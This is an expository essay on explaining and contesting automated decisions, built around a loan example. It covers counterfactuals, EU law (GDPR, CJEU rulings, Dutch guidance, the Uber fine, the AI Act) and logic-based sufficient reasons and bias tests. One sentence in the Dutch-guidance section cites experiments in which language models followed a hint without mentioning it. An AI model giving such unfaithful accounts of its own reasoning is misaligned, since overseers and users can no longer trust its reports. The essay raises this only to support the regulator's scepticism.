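Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find errors in an applicant's recorded data. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because her recorded debt is too high for her income. She would discover the error only if the explanation happened to mention the debt limit rather than some other feature, since she could then work out that she was already below it. Huang and Grote suggest asking applicants to confirm what the lender has on file instead.

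### Facts the model left out

A prediction may also be correct given the model's features but leave out an important fact. Suppose 60% of people with Ana's four feature values repay, but the rate is 80% among those whose break was parental leave. If the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, refusing Ana is correct based on the four features but incorrect once the lender knows her break was parental leave. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

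They also offer a proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender's probabilities are right. As stated, this holds only for a threshold of 50%. For example, if 71 of 100 applicants with identical features would repay, a lender with a threshold of 70% approves them all and makes 29 mistakes. Then it learns a new fact that divides them into 50 people with a 74% chance of repaying and 50 with a 68% chance. It now makes 47 mistakes, because it refuses the second 50, including 34 who would have repaid, and 13 of the people it approves default.

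The lender is still better off. If it earns $300 on a good loan and loses $700 on a bad one, its profit rises from $1,000 to $2,000. So the principle holds if one weighs mistakes by what they cost the lender, but more evidence can leave more good borrowers without a loan. Ana avoids this danger because she chooses what to send. The lender will know that, though, and may discount evidence applicants picked to help themselves.

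The lender has no figure like the 80% above because its past records don't distinguish parental leave from other breaks, so it can't calculate how much the new fact should count. Ana has to argue the point, perhaps with a letter from her employer confirming that she is back in her old job on her old salary, and somebody at the lender has to weigh it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this means negotiation, which they think matters most when the model is not very accurate or is uncertain about the person.

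An explanation can be valuable at this stage even though it proves nothing by itself. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned that vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. This counterfactual shows him which part of his medical history to mention. Similarly, Ana would not think to ask her employer for a letter unless she knew that the career break had counted.

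Yaojun also had to know about iron, fatigue and thalassaemia to make the connection, and many patients would not.

### Features that should not count

So far, the question has been whether the lender correctly judged Ana's chance of repaying. A decision can also be wrong because it depended on something the decision-maker should not have considered, and a counterfactual can be strong evidence of that. In Huang and Grote's example, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. They argue that the counterfactual about his race entitles him to demand a review, even if the one about experience involves a smaller change. This holds whether or not the employer's predictions were accurate.

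The counterfactual is often only part of the case. Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder who failed a series of personality tests, would need to show that a better score would have got him an interview, that his illness caused the low score, and that the illness had little to do with the job. He had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his illness had not affected his work. Another applicant with the same score and explanation, but without such reports, might have no case.

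Ana is in a similar position. The lender's explanation, "If you had not taken a recent career break, we would have approved your loan", doesn't mention parenthood. It becomes a ground for complaint when she adds that the break was parental leave and that lenders must not hold parental leave against applicants. The lender may dispute the second claim.

However, the employer decides which explanation to send. It can truthfully tell Kenji about the extra year of experience and leave out the rest. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes the same imbalance of power, and adds that giving people many explanations, the obvious solution, may eventually reveal the whole model.

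A single explanation can't serve every purpose. An explanation that offers recourse has to concern things people can change, but most of the features that shouldn't count in a decision, such as race or age, are things they can't.

Ruling out discrimination requires testing combinations of features as well as each feature alone. An applicant might still be refused if she were white, or if she were a man, but get an interview if she were a white man. The number of tests grows quickly, from three for two yes/no features to 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

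### Enough for a review or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals but think the right one can support a challenge, while Freiesleben and colleagues think counterfactuals are insufficient. Much of this disagreement comes from their different standards of evidence. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and they ask only for enough to trigger a review, which means showing a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues look for enough evidence to overturn the decision, though they agree that a strange explanation may be a starting point for a challenge.

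Justifying a review takes much less evidence than justifying a loan, because an unnecessary review costs the lender much less than a bad loan. Suppose a review takes $50 of staff time, and the lender gains $300 whenever it discovers a borrower who would have repaid. Reviewing a refusal is then worthwhile for the lender if the chance of such a discovery is better than one in six. If the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment to lend without a review, plenty of evidence will be strong enough to justify a review but too weak to justify a loan on its own.

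By this measure, a corrected record that changes the model's output is enough for a reversal. Disagreement among models is enough for a review, and a counterfactual that defies common sense usually is too. Parental leave could justify either a reversal or a review, depending on how good Ana's evidence is and whether the lender already has a policy about it.

The standard explains only part of the disagreement. The explanation "If you had been white, we would have offered you an interview" may be enough to reverse a decision without further evidence, because the objection is to any use of race. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude such objections, so their results don't count against objections of this kind.

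### Letting applicants run the model

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to query the model themselves a limited number of times, so that decision-makers can't just choose convenient explanations. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to have such access, mainly so that they can test corrected data.

If Ana asked about the career break, the debt and the guarantor, she would learn that only the break could have changed the decision by itself, whatever the lender wrote in its letter.

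*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) works out a similar scheme in detail. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered copies of the application to the same version of the model. If a change that shouldn't matter moved the result across the threshold, the person could appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. Stewart's example is Maria, who is 58 and gets 0.42 from a hiring program that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The higher score doesn't get her the job, but if she appeals, the employer has to justify the difference.

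Stewart also reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people without it won 1 of 11. Four of the losers had received detailed explanations. Stewart stresses that these figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart, who classified all the cases alone, also counted borderline litigants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which already makes winning more likely.

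The most obvious drawback for the lender is that its model may not stay secret. Ana's rule has only 16 possible cases, so 15 questions would reveal all of it. Stewart expects the limit of 50 to prevent this in realistic systems, but whether it does depends on the model and on what the answers contain. If the model is a weighted sum of 30 features, anyone who gets exact scores for 31 well-chosen applications can solve for all 30 weights and the constant. Stewart's scheme returns scores. Answering only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal much less, though refused applicants could still pool their questions.

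Huang and Grote also worry about privacy, since answers can reveal sensitive information. People who understand a model can also adjust their applications to suit it, and well-off people tend to be better placed to do so. The lender could cheat too, by making its model behave well when applicants are testing it and discriminate the rest of the time. Stewart compares this to carmakers' fraud in emissions tests, and suggests remedies including penalties and unannounced tests by regulators.

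Staff may be the largest expense. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but might not have connected it to a personality test, so he might have used his questions on something else. Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, therefore want case workers who know the model and earlier complaints and can suggest what to ask. They leave open how much of this expense is tolerable. However, some of the work does not need an expert. Stewart estimates that a standard set of 10 to 15 tests would cover the usual protected characteristics. A lender could run these tests automatically after every refusal and reserve case workers for people whose results look odd or whose circumstances the model has no feature for.

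## What the law lets people demand and dispute

So far, Ana has depended on the lender's goodwill for an explanation or a review. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives her some rights she can enforce. The most relevant are in Article 22, on automated decisions, and Article 15, on access to information.

### Decisions without a person

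Article 22 covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that European data protection authorities read the article as a ban that organisations must comply with even if nobody complains.

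The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender would probably rely on the contract or on consent. It would then have to let Ana bring in a member of staff, give her side and contest the decision. A welfare office is more likely to rely on a law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require them to include a right to contest.

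Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to know whether an organisation makes such decisions about them and, if it does, to get "meaningful information about the logic involved". "Logic" here means the method of the decision, not formal logic. The Court of Justice of the European Union observed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles".

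Article 15 also lets people see the data an organisation holds on them, and Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. These rights apply whether a person or a program made the decision, so Ana could have a wrongly recorded career break corrected even if a loan officer had refused her the loan.

### Scores that count as decisions

Many lenders buy a credit score from an agency and then decide for themselves whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the agency's score can itself be an automated decision if, in Rijo's summary, the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, the best-known German agency, had argued that it made no decisions about anybody because the lenders did. If the court had accepted this, applicants could have got stuck between a bank that doesn't know how the score was calculated and an agency that doesn't decide on the loan.

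The ruling does not define "strongly" as a percentage. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If Ana's lender bought its scores from an agency and refused everyone below a threshold, she could demand an explanation from the agency. If the lender gave the score no more weight than her bank statements and an interview, she probably couldn't.

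### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its method. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and in 2019 the court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the agency had already complied.

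CK sued again. By then, there were clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, since the score it had sent her showed very good credit. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

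The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required so much. In February 2025 the Court answered that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this duty, because most people couldn't understand either. The agency doesn't have to disclose its whole algorithm, but it can't cite the algorithm's complexity as a reason not to explain it.

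Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble. The Court held that it does, because people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. This is close to one of the moral arguments for explanations.

Some post-hoc explanations might not satisfy the words "actually applied". For example, a letter based on the LIME sum for Ana's refusal would describe a procedure that the lender does not use, since the sum and the lender's rule give different results for some applicants. However, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

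It would be risky for a lender to take this as permission to send whichever counterfactual it finds convenient. If a letter mentioned only Ana's debt and her lack of a guarantor, she could not learn from it that the lender had also used her career break.

A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge could compare the letter to Ana with the lender's real rule without showing her the rule, although she would have to trust the judge's comparison.

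CK waited more than five years after her first court victory for this answer. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

### Dutch guidance on opaque models

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published 31 pages of draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), organisations would have to give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision. Anyone who asked would also get a personal explanation, normally within a month, covering the data used, the weight of each factor and how they led to the outcome.

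How hard this is depends on the model. The AP's easiest example is a formula that prices a house at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, so an 80-square-metre house costs €500,000. The AP puts small decision trees and short sets of rules in the same group, and the rule used on Ana would belong there too.

For larger models, the AP suggests SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals, but it has doubts about all of them. It cites a study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. Organisations may therefore have to add information of their own. According to the AP, no adequate technique seems to exist yet for the most opaque models. It wants organisations to find out whether they will be able to explain a model's decisions before they use it.

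If the AP enforced this strictly, a lender could not let such a model refuse people on its own, however accurate it was. This would go further than Rudin's proposal to forbid opaque models when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. But the lender could still use the model to advise a loan officer, as long as the officer really made the decision.

The draft also rejects a language model's explanations of its own answers. A model asked for the square root of 9 may answer 3 and explain that 3 times 3 is 9. This shows that the answer is right but not how the model found it. The experiments in which models followed a hint without mentioning it support the AP's view. The objection wouldn't apply if a lender tested the model by rerunning Ana's application without the career break.

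Some of the advice is about plain writing. An Amsterdam court found words such as "may" and "possibly" too vague for an explanation, and the AP tells organisations to avoid them. A lender should name the factor that mattered most, such as the size of the loan, rather than give an internal code for it.

The AP mentions a Finnish case to show what an explanation can reveal. A man who was refused a loan asked why and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. Like Kenji, the rejected job applicant, he could complain even if the prediction was accurate.

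The AP would let an organisation say less if the organisation could show a concrete risk that applicants would game the system. A general worry about its business interests would not be enough. The organisation would still have to explain as much as possible, say that it was withholding information, and tell people where to complain.

The consultation closed on 26 May. According to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the notice for a workshop that month, the AP planned to publish the guidance later in 2026. It does not seem to have published a final version by early December.

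### Uber's driver suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The AP says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed against the fine.

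Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber disputes some of the facts, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human review. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, which could happen when a system flagged a driver as having taken a detour to raise the fare.

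The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, not on the number of drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the fine was about 1.85% of turnover, while the legal maximum is 4%.

The AP's main objection was that no person had looked at the drivers' cases before they were suspended. That was a violation whether or not they deserved suspension. This makes Article 22 easier to enforce, because a regulator can establish that nobody was involved without working out whether a rating was fair. But a driver can be right about the violation and still not know whether a proper review would have saved the account.

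The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, either. PersonalData.io, a digital-rights group that helped them seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, the original complaint was made on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, so the AP took about six years to decide.

### Rights that people don't know about

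Both cases began with complaints, but many people wouldn't know that they could complain. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports a survey of 1,480 Dutch adults, carried out for the AP in April 2025 and published a year later. In the survey, 37% did not know of their right to human intervention in automated decisions, while 89% knew that they could ask what an organisation does with their data. The results suggest that some of the correct answers were guesses, since 37% also said they had a right that the researchers had made up, the right "not to be treated by a computer".

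In the same survey, 19% said that an organisation had made a decision against them without being able to explain why. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% (about 14 people) contacted the AP and 39% didn't complain. The most common reason for not complaining was not knowing that it was possible. Only 15% of the people invited completed the survey, so those who took part may have been more interested in the subject than most.

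Some organisations don't know the rules either. In October 2026 the AP reported on its check of 29 Dutch debt collection agencies, which use AI to estimate whether people will pay and to search for information about them, including on social media. ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* reports that the AP sees a real chance that agencies make forbidden automated decisions without realising it. According to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), the industry association said it couldn't yet judge whether the sample was typical of its members. It agreed that a person should assess decisions with serious consequences for a debtor.

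### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when software doesn't make the decision alone. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, it covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation makes with the help of a high-risk AI system. The person affected can ask that organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The company that built the system doesn't have to answer. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so Ana could use this right to get an explanation, though not a review, even if a loan officer had made the final decision.

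It is not entirely clear when she could start relying on Article 86. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, but keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. Article 86 is in another chapter, so on a literal reading it already applies.

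But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the postponed sections contain the rules on which systems count as high-risk. They also contain developers' duty to give customers the instructions a lender would need to explain the system. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk yet, so it owes Ana nothing under Article 86. She could reply that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted to. The lender's argument seems slightly stronger, because a right that covers only high-risk systems has little to apply to until the classification rules take effect. Ana would be wise not to count on Article 86 before December 2027.

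### Britain, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part of it. According to Rijo, organisations there have generally been allowed to make significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026 if they provide safeguards, though stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a company can now rely on its "legitimate interests" and no longer needs a contract, a law or consent. The company must still tell people about the decisions and offer a way to contest them that includes human review.

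The difference might be small for Ana, because an EU lender that used the contract exception would owe her much the same safeguards. The UK change matters more to people who have no contract with the organisation and never gave consent. Mills & Reeve also warn that the change would not necessarily have made Uber's process legal in Britain.

The EU may move in a similar direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that the proposal would let a company leave a decision entirely to software even if a person could have made it. The proposal had not become law when the AP fined Uber.

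California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and Colorado's are due on the same day. The Californian rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. People will be able to ask how a business used the technology on them and, in many cases, to opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

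### Human review in name only

Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. If a loan officer really considers Ana's application, she has no right to contest the decision under that article. She may also lose the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), which requires information "at least" about solely automated decisions. That wording leaves room for a wider duty but doesn't clearly create one.

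European guidelines from 2017 required more than "a token review", Rijo notes, so having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal would not be enough for a lender. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that the AP applied the same standard to Uber, requiring that a human review be able to change the outcome. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* adds that the reviewer needs enough information and the authority to depart from the system's recommendation.

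Ana can't tell from her letter whether anybody met this standard. If one employee confirms 200 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day, each gets an average of 2.4 minutes, which suggests that the employee barely looks at them. A lack of reversals would prove little, since the model could have been right every time. A regulator could learn more by slipping in a few applications that the model plainly got wrong and counting how many the employee catches.

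### A right to contest with little procedure

Even when Article 22 applies, it says very little about how a challenge should work. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban point out this gap and argue that the United States should adopt its own right to contest, modelled on due process. They distinguish systems for contesting decisions that have detailed rules from those that have loose standards, and systems that mainly offer a procedure from those that give people substantive rights, which affect what the correct outcome is.

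The GDPR is fairly flexible, since it requires "suitable measures" and mostly leaves the organisation to choose them. The organisation normally has a month to answer a request. But the regulation doesn't specify whether the reviewer may be the colleague who confirmed the original refusal, how much evidence is enough, or when the organisation has to change its decision. This flexibility lets the same article cover a blocked driver and a refused borrower, whose disputes call for different evidence.

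Article 22 also leaves the lender a lot of discretion. If Ana sent her employer's letter about the parental leave, someone at the lender would have to consider it, but could still treat the leave like any other break in employment and refuse her again. She could complain to the data protection authority or go to court, but Article 22 gives neither of them a rule for how much her parental leave should count.

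## Explanations derived by logic from the model itself

LIME, Anchors and SHAP can all work by feeding a model altered applications and recording its outputs, so their results are usually estimates. Someone who has the model itself, such as the lender or an auditor, can instead translate its formula into logic and prove that certain facts about Ana were enough for a refusal, whatever the rest of her application contained. Marques-Silva dates the start of this research field, logic-based explainability, to 2018 or 2019.

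### Sufficient reasons

Ana's whole application trivially guarantees the refusal. A sufficient reason is a set of her facts that still guarantees it but has nothing superfluous in it. In symbols, with v for Ana's case and κ for the function from cases to decisions, a set X of features is a sufficient reason if

- κ(x) = κ(v) for every possible case x that agrees with v on X, and
- no smaller set contained in X has this property.

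Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use the term "sufficient reason", while Marques-Silva calls the same thing an abductive explanation. Ana's refusal has two:

- She has had a recent career break and has high debt.
- She has had a recent career break and has no guarantor.

The break rules out the employment route to a loan, and either high debt or the lack of a guarantor rules out the other route. The break alone doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the lender approves people with a recent break who have a guarantor and no high debt. High debt and no guarantor don't guarantee a refusal either, because the lender still approves applicants who have a job and no recent break.

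"Nothing superfluous" doesn't mean "as short as possible". The same decision can have one sufficient reason with two facts and another with nine.

### What would have to change

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that, if changed, could have changed the decision while everything else stayed the same. Formally, a set Y qualifies if some possible case agrees with v on every feature outside Y but gets a different decision, and no smaller set contained in Y has this property. Ana's refusal also has two contrastive explanations, {career break} and {debt, guarantor}.

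A contrastive explanation is close to a counterfactual one, but it doesn't use a measure of distance. A lender that had to send the complete list of contrastive explanations couldn't leave out the career break, the part Ana might object to.

The list would also help her with mistakes in her record, because correcting them can change the decision only if the wrong entries include every feature in at least one contrastive explanation. If a clerk wrongly recorded high debt and also overlooked a guarantor, correcting both would get her the loan, but correcting only one would not.

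Each of the two lists determines the other. A sufficient reason for Ana's refusal has to include at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, so it must contain the career break and either the debt or the guarantor. This gives exactly the two reasons above. Likewise, a contrastive explanation has to include at least one feature from each sufficient reason. The career break is in both reasons, so it is enough by itself. An explanation that leaves it out must include the debt from one reason and the guarantor from the other.

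This works for any model because a set of fixed features fails to guarantee the decision exactly when changing some of the other features could flip it, that is, when a whole contrastive explanation lies outside the set. So a set guarantees the decision exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation.

Employment appears in neither list, so Marques-Silva would call it irrelevant to this refusal. Ana's job would have mattered a lot if she hadn't taken the break.

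### Finding a reason without listing every case

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, describe a simple way to find a sufficient reason. It starts with all the facts of the case and tries to drop them one at a time. Each time, a program called a solver checks whether the remaining facts still guarantee the decision. If they do, the fact goes; otherwise it stays. For Ana, this takes four steps:

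| Fact to drop | Facts that would remain | Could anyone with these facts get a loan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | Career break, high debt, no guarantor | No | Drop it |
| Career break | High debt, no guarantor | Yes, if employed with no break | Keep it |
| High debt | Career break, no guarantor | No | Drop it |
| No guarantor | Career break | Yes, with a guarantor and no high debt | Keep it |

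The result is "career break and no guarantor". Working through the facts from the bottom of the table to the top gives "career break and high debt" instead, so the sufficient reason found depends on the order. One pass is always enough, because a fact that was needed when more of the others were fixed is still needed when fewer are.

A model with 30 yes/no features therefore needs 30 checks. Each check may cover hundreds of millions of possible applicants, but the solver looks for a contradiction instead of testing them one by one. For the first row of the table, it receives the statement "career break, and high debt, and no guarantor, and the model approves". Approval requires either no career break or no high debt, so the statement contradicts itself and no such applicant can exist.

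Neural networks need more work because they consist of arithmetic. In a common type, each artificial neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, and otherwise outputs 0. Ignatiev and colleagues express this with constraints. Suppose a neuron's sum is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. They write

2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = y − s

where neither y nor s may be negative and at least one of them must be 0. Then y is the neuron's output. If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the sum is 4, so y = 4 and s = 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the sum is −2, so y = 0 and s = 2. Doing this for every neuron turns the network into a long list of constraints. The solver adds the facts that remain fixed and the condition that the decision is different, and either finds a case that satisfies everything or proves that there is none.

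In experiments on tables with 9 to 32 features, finding a reason usually took a fraction of a second per case, although the networks had only 10 to 20 neurons in their hidden layer. Searching for the shortest possible reason was much slower. It exceeded the half-hour limit on three of the datasets, and where it finished, the reasons were only slightly shorter.

All this requires the model's weights, so Ana couldn't do it herself. But she could sometimes refute a false claim. If the lender said her career break alone guaranteed a refusal, and it let her test altered applications, a single approval of an application with a recent break would disprove the claim.

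### The complete reason and a test for bias

A decision can have a huge number of sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth join them all with "or" to form what they call the complete reason. Ana's simplifies to

career break and (high debt or no guarantor)

These methods first convert the model into a circuit of and-gates and or-gates that makes the same decisions. From a suitable circuit, a program can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, even when there are too many sufficient reasons to list. However, a large model may not convert into a manageable circuit.

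With this method, a lender can also answer "what if" questions precisely. Darwiche and Hirth allow statements of the form "the decision would be the same even if X were different, because of Y", where Y must be the only sufficient reason in the changed case. Ana's lender could correctly write that it would have refused her even if she had a guarantor, because of her recent career break and high debt. This would have spared her from asking her brother to sign as guarantor when it would not have changed the decision.

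They also propose a test for bias. Some features are protected, meaning that they shouldn't affect the decision. A decision is biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. Their theorem is that **a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature.**

If some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, its facts guarantee the decision whatever the protected features are, so the decision isn't biased. If every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, the unprotected facts can't guarantee the decision by themselves, because if they did, they would contain a sufficient reason without a protected feature. So some change to the protected features alone must reverse the decision.

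If the career break counts as protected, Ana's refusal is biased, since the break is in both of her sufficient reasons.

The test also detects bias when changing any single protected feature would leave the decision the same. Darwiche and Hirth imagine a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Bob is a man from a rich town who has good grades but failed the exam. He would still be admitted if only his sex or only his home town were different. But his sufficient reasons are "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich town", and the decision is biased because both contain a protected feature. A woman from a poorer town with the same grades and exam result would be rejected.

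An unbiased decision can still show that the model is biased. Suppose Ben is unemployed, has had a recent career break, has high debt and has no guarantor. The lender would have refused him even without the break, because "unemployed and no guarantor" is a sufficient reason that doesn't include it. By the theorem, his refusal is not biased. But "career break and high debt" is also a sufficient reason, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that a model is biased if even one of its decisions has a sufficient reason containing a protected feature. Ben couldn't complain that his own refusal was biased, but his file would be evidence for Ana's complaint.

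The theorem also limits how much a lender can hide by choosing a convenient explanation. Every sufficient reason for Ana's decision includes the break, so the lender couldn't omit it as it could with a counterfactual. The lender could still send Ben a sufficient reason that omits the break.

Somebody still has to decide which features count as protected. The lender has no feature for parenthood, so the test finds nothing unless a law, a regulator or the lender itself treats career breaks as a proxy for it. Darwiche and Hirth evidently have such proxies in mind, since they list zip codes with gender and ethnicity as examples of protected features. But protecting all career breaks would also protect people whose breaks had nothing to do with children.

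### SHAP by the same standard

SHAP gave Ana's employment a larger value (+0.109) than her high debt (−0.099), although employment is irrelevant to her refusal and debt is not.

Marques-Silva and his colleague Xuanxiang Huang have found worse examples. The simplest, which appears in the 2025 paper by Marques-Silva and colleagues, is a model with two yes/no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
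|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, only the first feature matters, because its value of 1 makes the output 1 whatever the second feature is.

SHAP starts from the average output, 0.75. Fixing the first feature raises this to 1, and fixing the second then changes nothing. In the other order, fixing the second feature raises the average from 0.75 to 1.25, and fixing the first lowers it to 1. The first feature's contributions are therefore +0.25 and −0.25, which average to 0. The second feature's are 0 and +0.5, which average to 0.25. SHAP gives all the credit to the feature that makes no difference. Better sampling wouldn't help, because this calculation is already exact.

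Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that people should stop using existing versions of SHAP wherever explanations have to be rigorous.

A defender could reply that SHAP is meant to measure something different, namely how much each fact changes the model's expected output, averaged over the orders in which one might learn the facts. Someone who knew nothing else about Ana would be right to think a loan more likely after learning that she has a job. The positive sign also shows that employment counted in her favour, so a reader would have to ignore the sign to conclude that it helped cause the refusal.

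That is a fair defence of Ana's +0.109. It works less well for the small model, where a user who asks which feature determined the output sees that feature given a value of 0. Few people who receive SHAP values want to know how a stranger's expectations would change on average.

The 2025 paper keeps Shapley's formula but changes the values it uses, producing scores called nuSHAP. The paper notes that measures of voting power have used Shapley's method since 1954 without this problem. Those measures give a group of voters the value 1 if it can win a vote and 0 if it can't. Similarly, nuSHAP gives a set of facts the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. For Ana, the career break scores 2/3, high debt and the missing guarantor score 1/6 each, and employment scores 0. These scores agree with the logic, but they no longer show that having a job generally helps.

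### Checking other explanations

A solver can also test explanations from other methods. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested the rules that Anchors produced for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They looked for any possible input that fitted a rule but got a different prediction. They found one in more than 99% of cases on two of the five datasets, and in more than 80% on two others.

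In one example, a model that classifies animals calls a pit viper a reptile. The anchor for this was that the animal has no hair, teeth or fins and produces no milk. A toad in the same dataset also fits that description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A genuine sufficient reason was longer: the animal has a backbone and a tail, has no feathers, fins or legs, and produces no milk.

These failure rates sound worse than they are. An Anchors rule is only supposed to hold for most altered cases, for example 95% of them, but here a single exception among all possible inputs counts as a failure. Some of those inputs may describe animals that couldn't exist. The toad is a real entry in the data, though, and a person reading the rule "if no hair, milk, teeth or fins, then reptile" would be unlikely to guess that it has exceptions.

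The solver can also repair a faulty rule by adding facts until the guarantee holds and then removing any that are unnecessary. If Anchors produced a rule that explained the refusal by Ana's career break alone, the repair would add either her debt or her lack of a guarantor. Ignatiev and colleagues report that their program took about as long as LIME and Anchors.

Readable models don't always give minimal reasons either. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) discusses a decision tree that checks five facts before reaching a certain result, although two of them guarantee it. A tree for Ana's loan might check that she is employed, has had a recent break and has no guarantor, and then refuse her. Her employment is on that path, but she would be refused whether or not she was employed.

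Marques-Silva takes this as evidence that such models are not self-explanatory. That seems too strong. The path through the tree correctly shows how the model reached its decision, and Ana could easily follow it, but it doesn't show which of the facts were needed for the refusal.

### From loan tables to images

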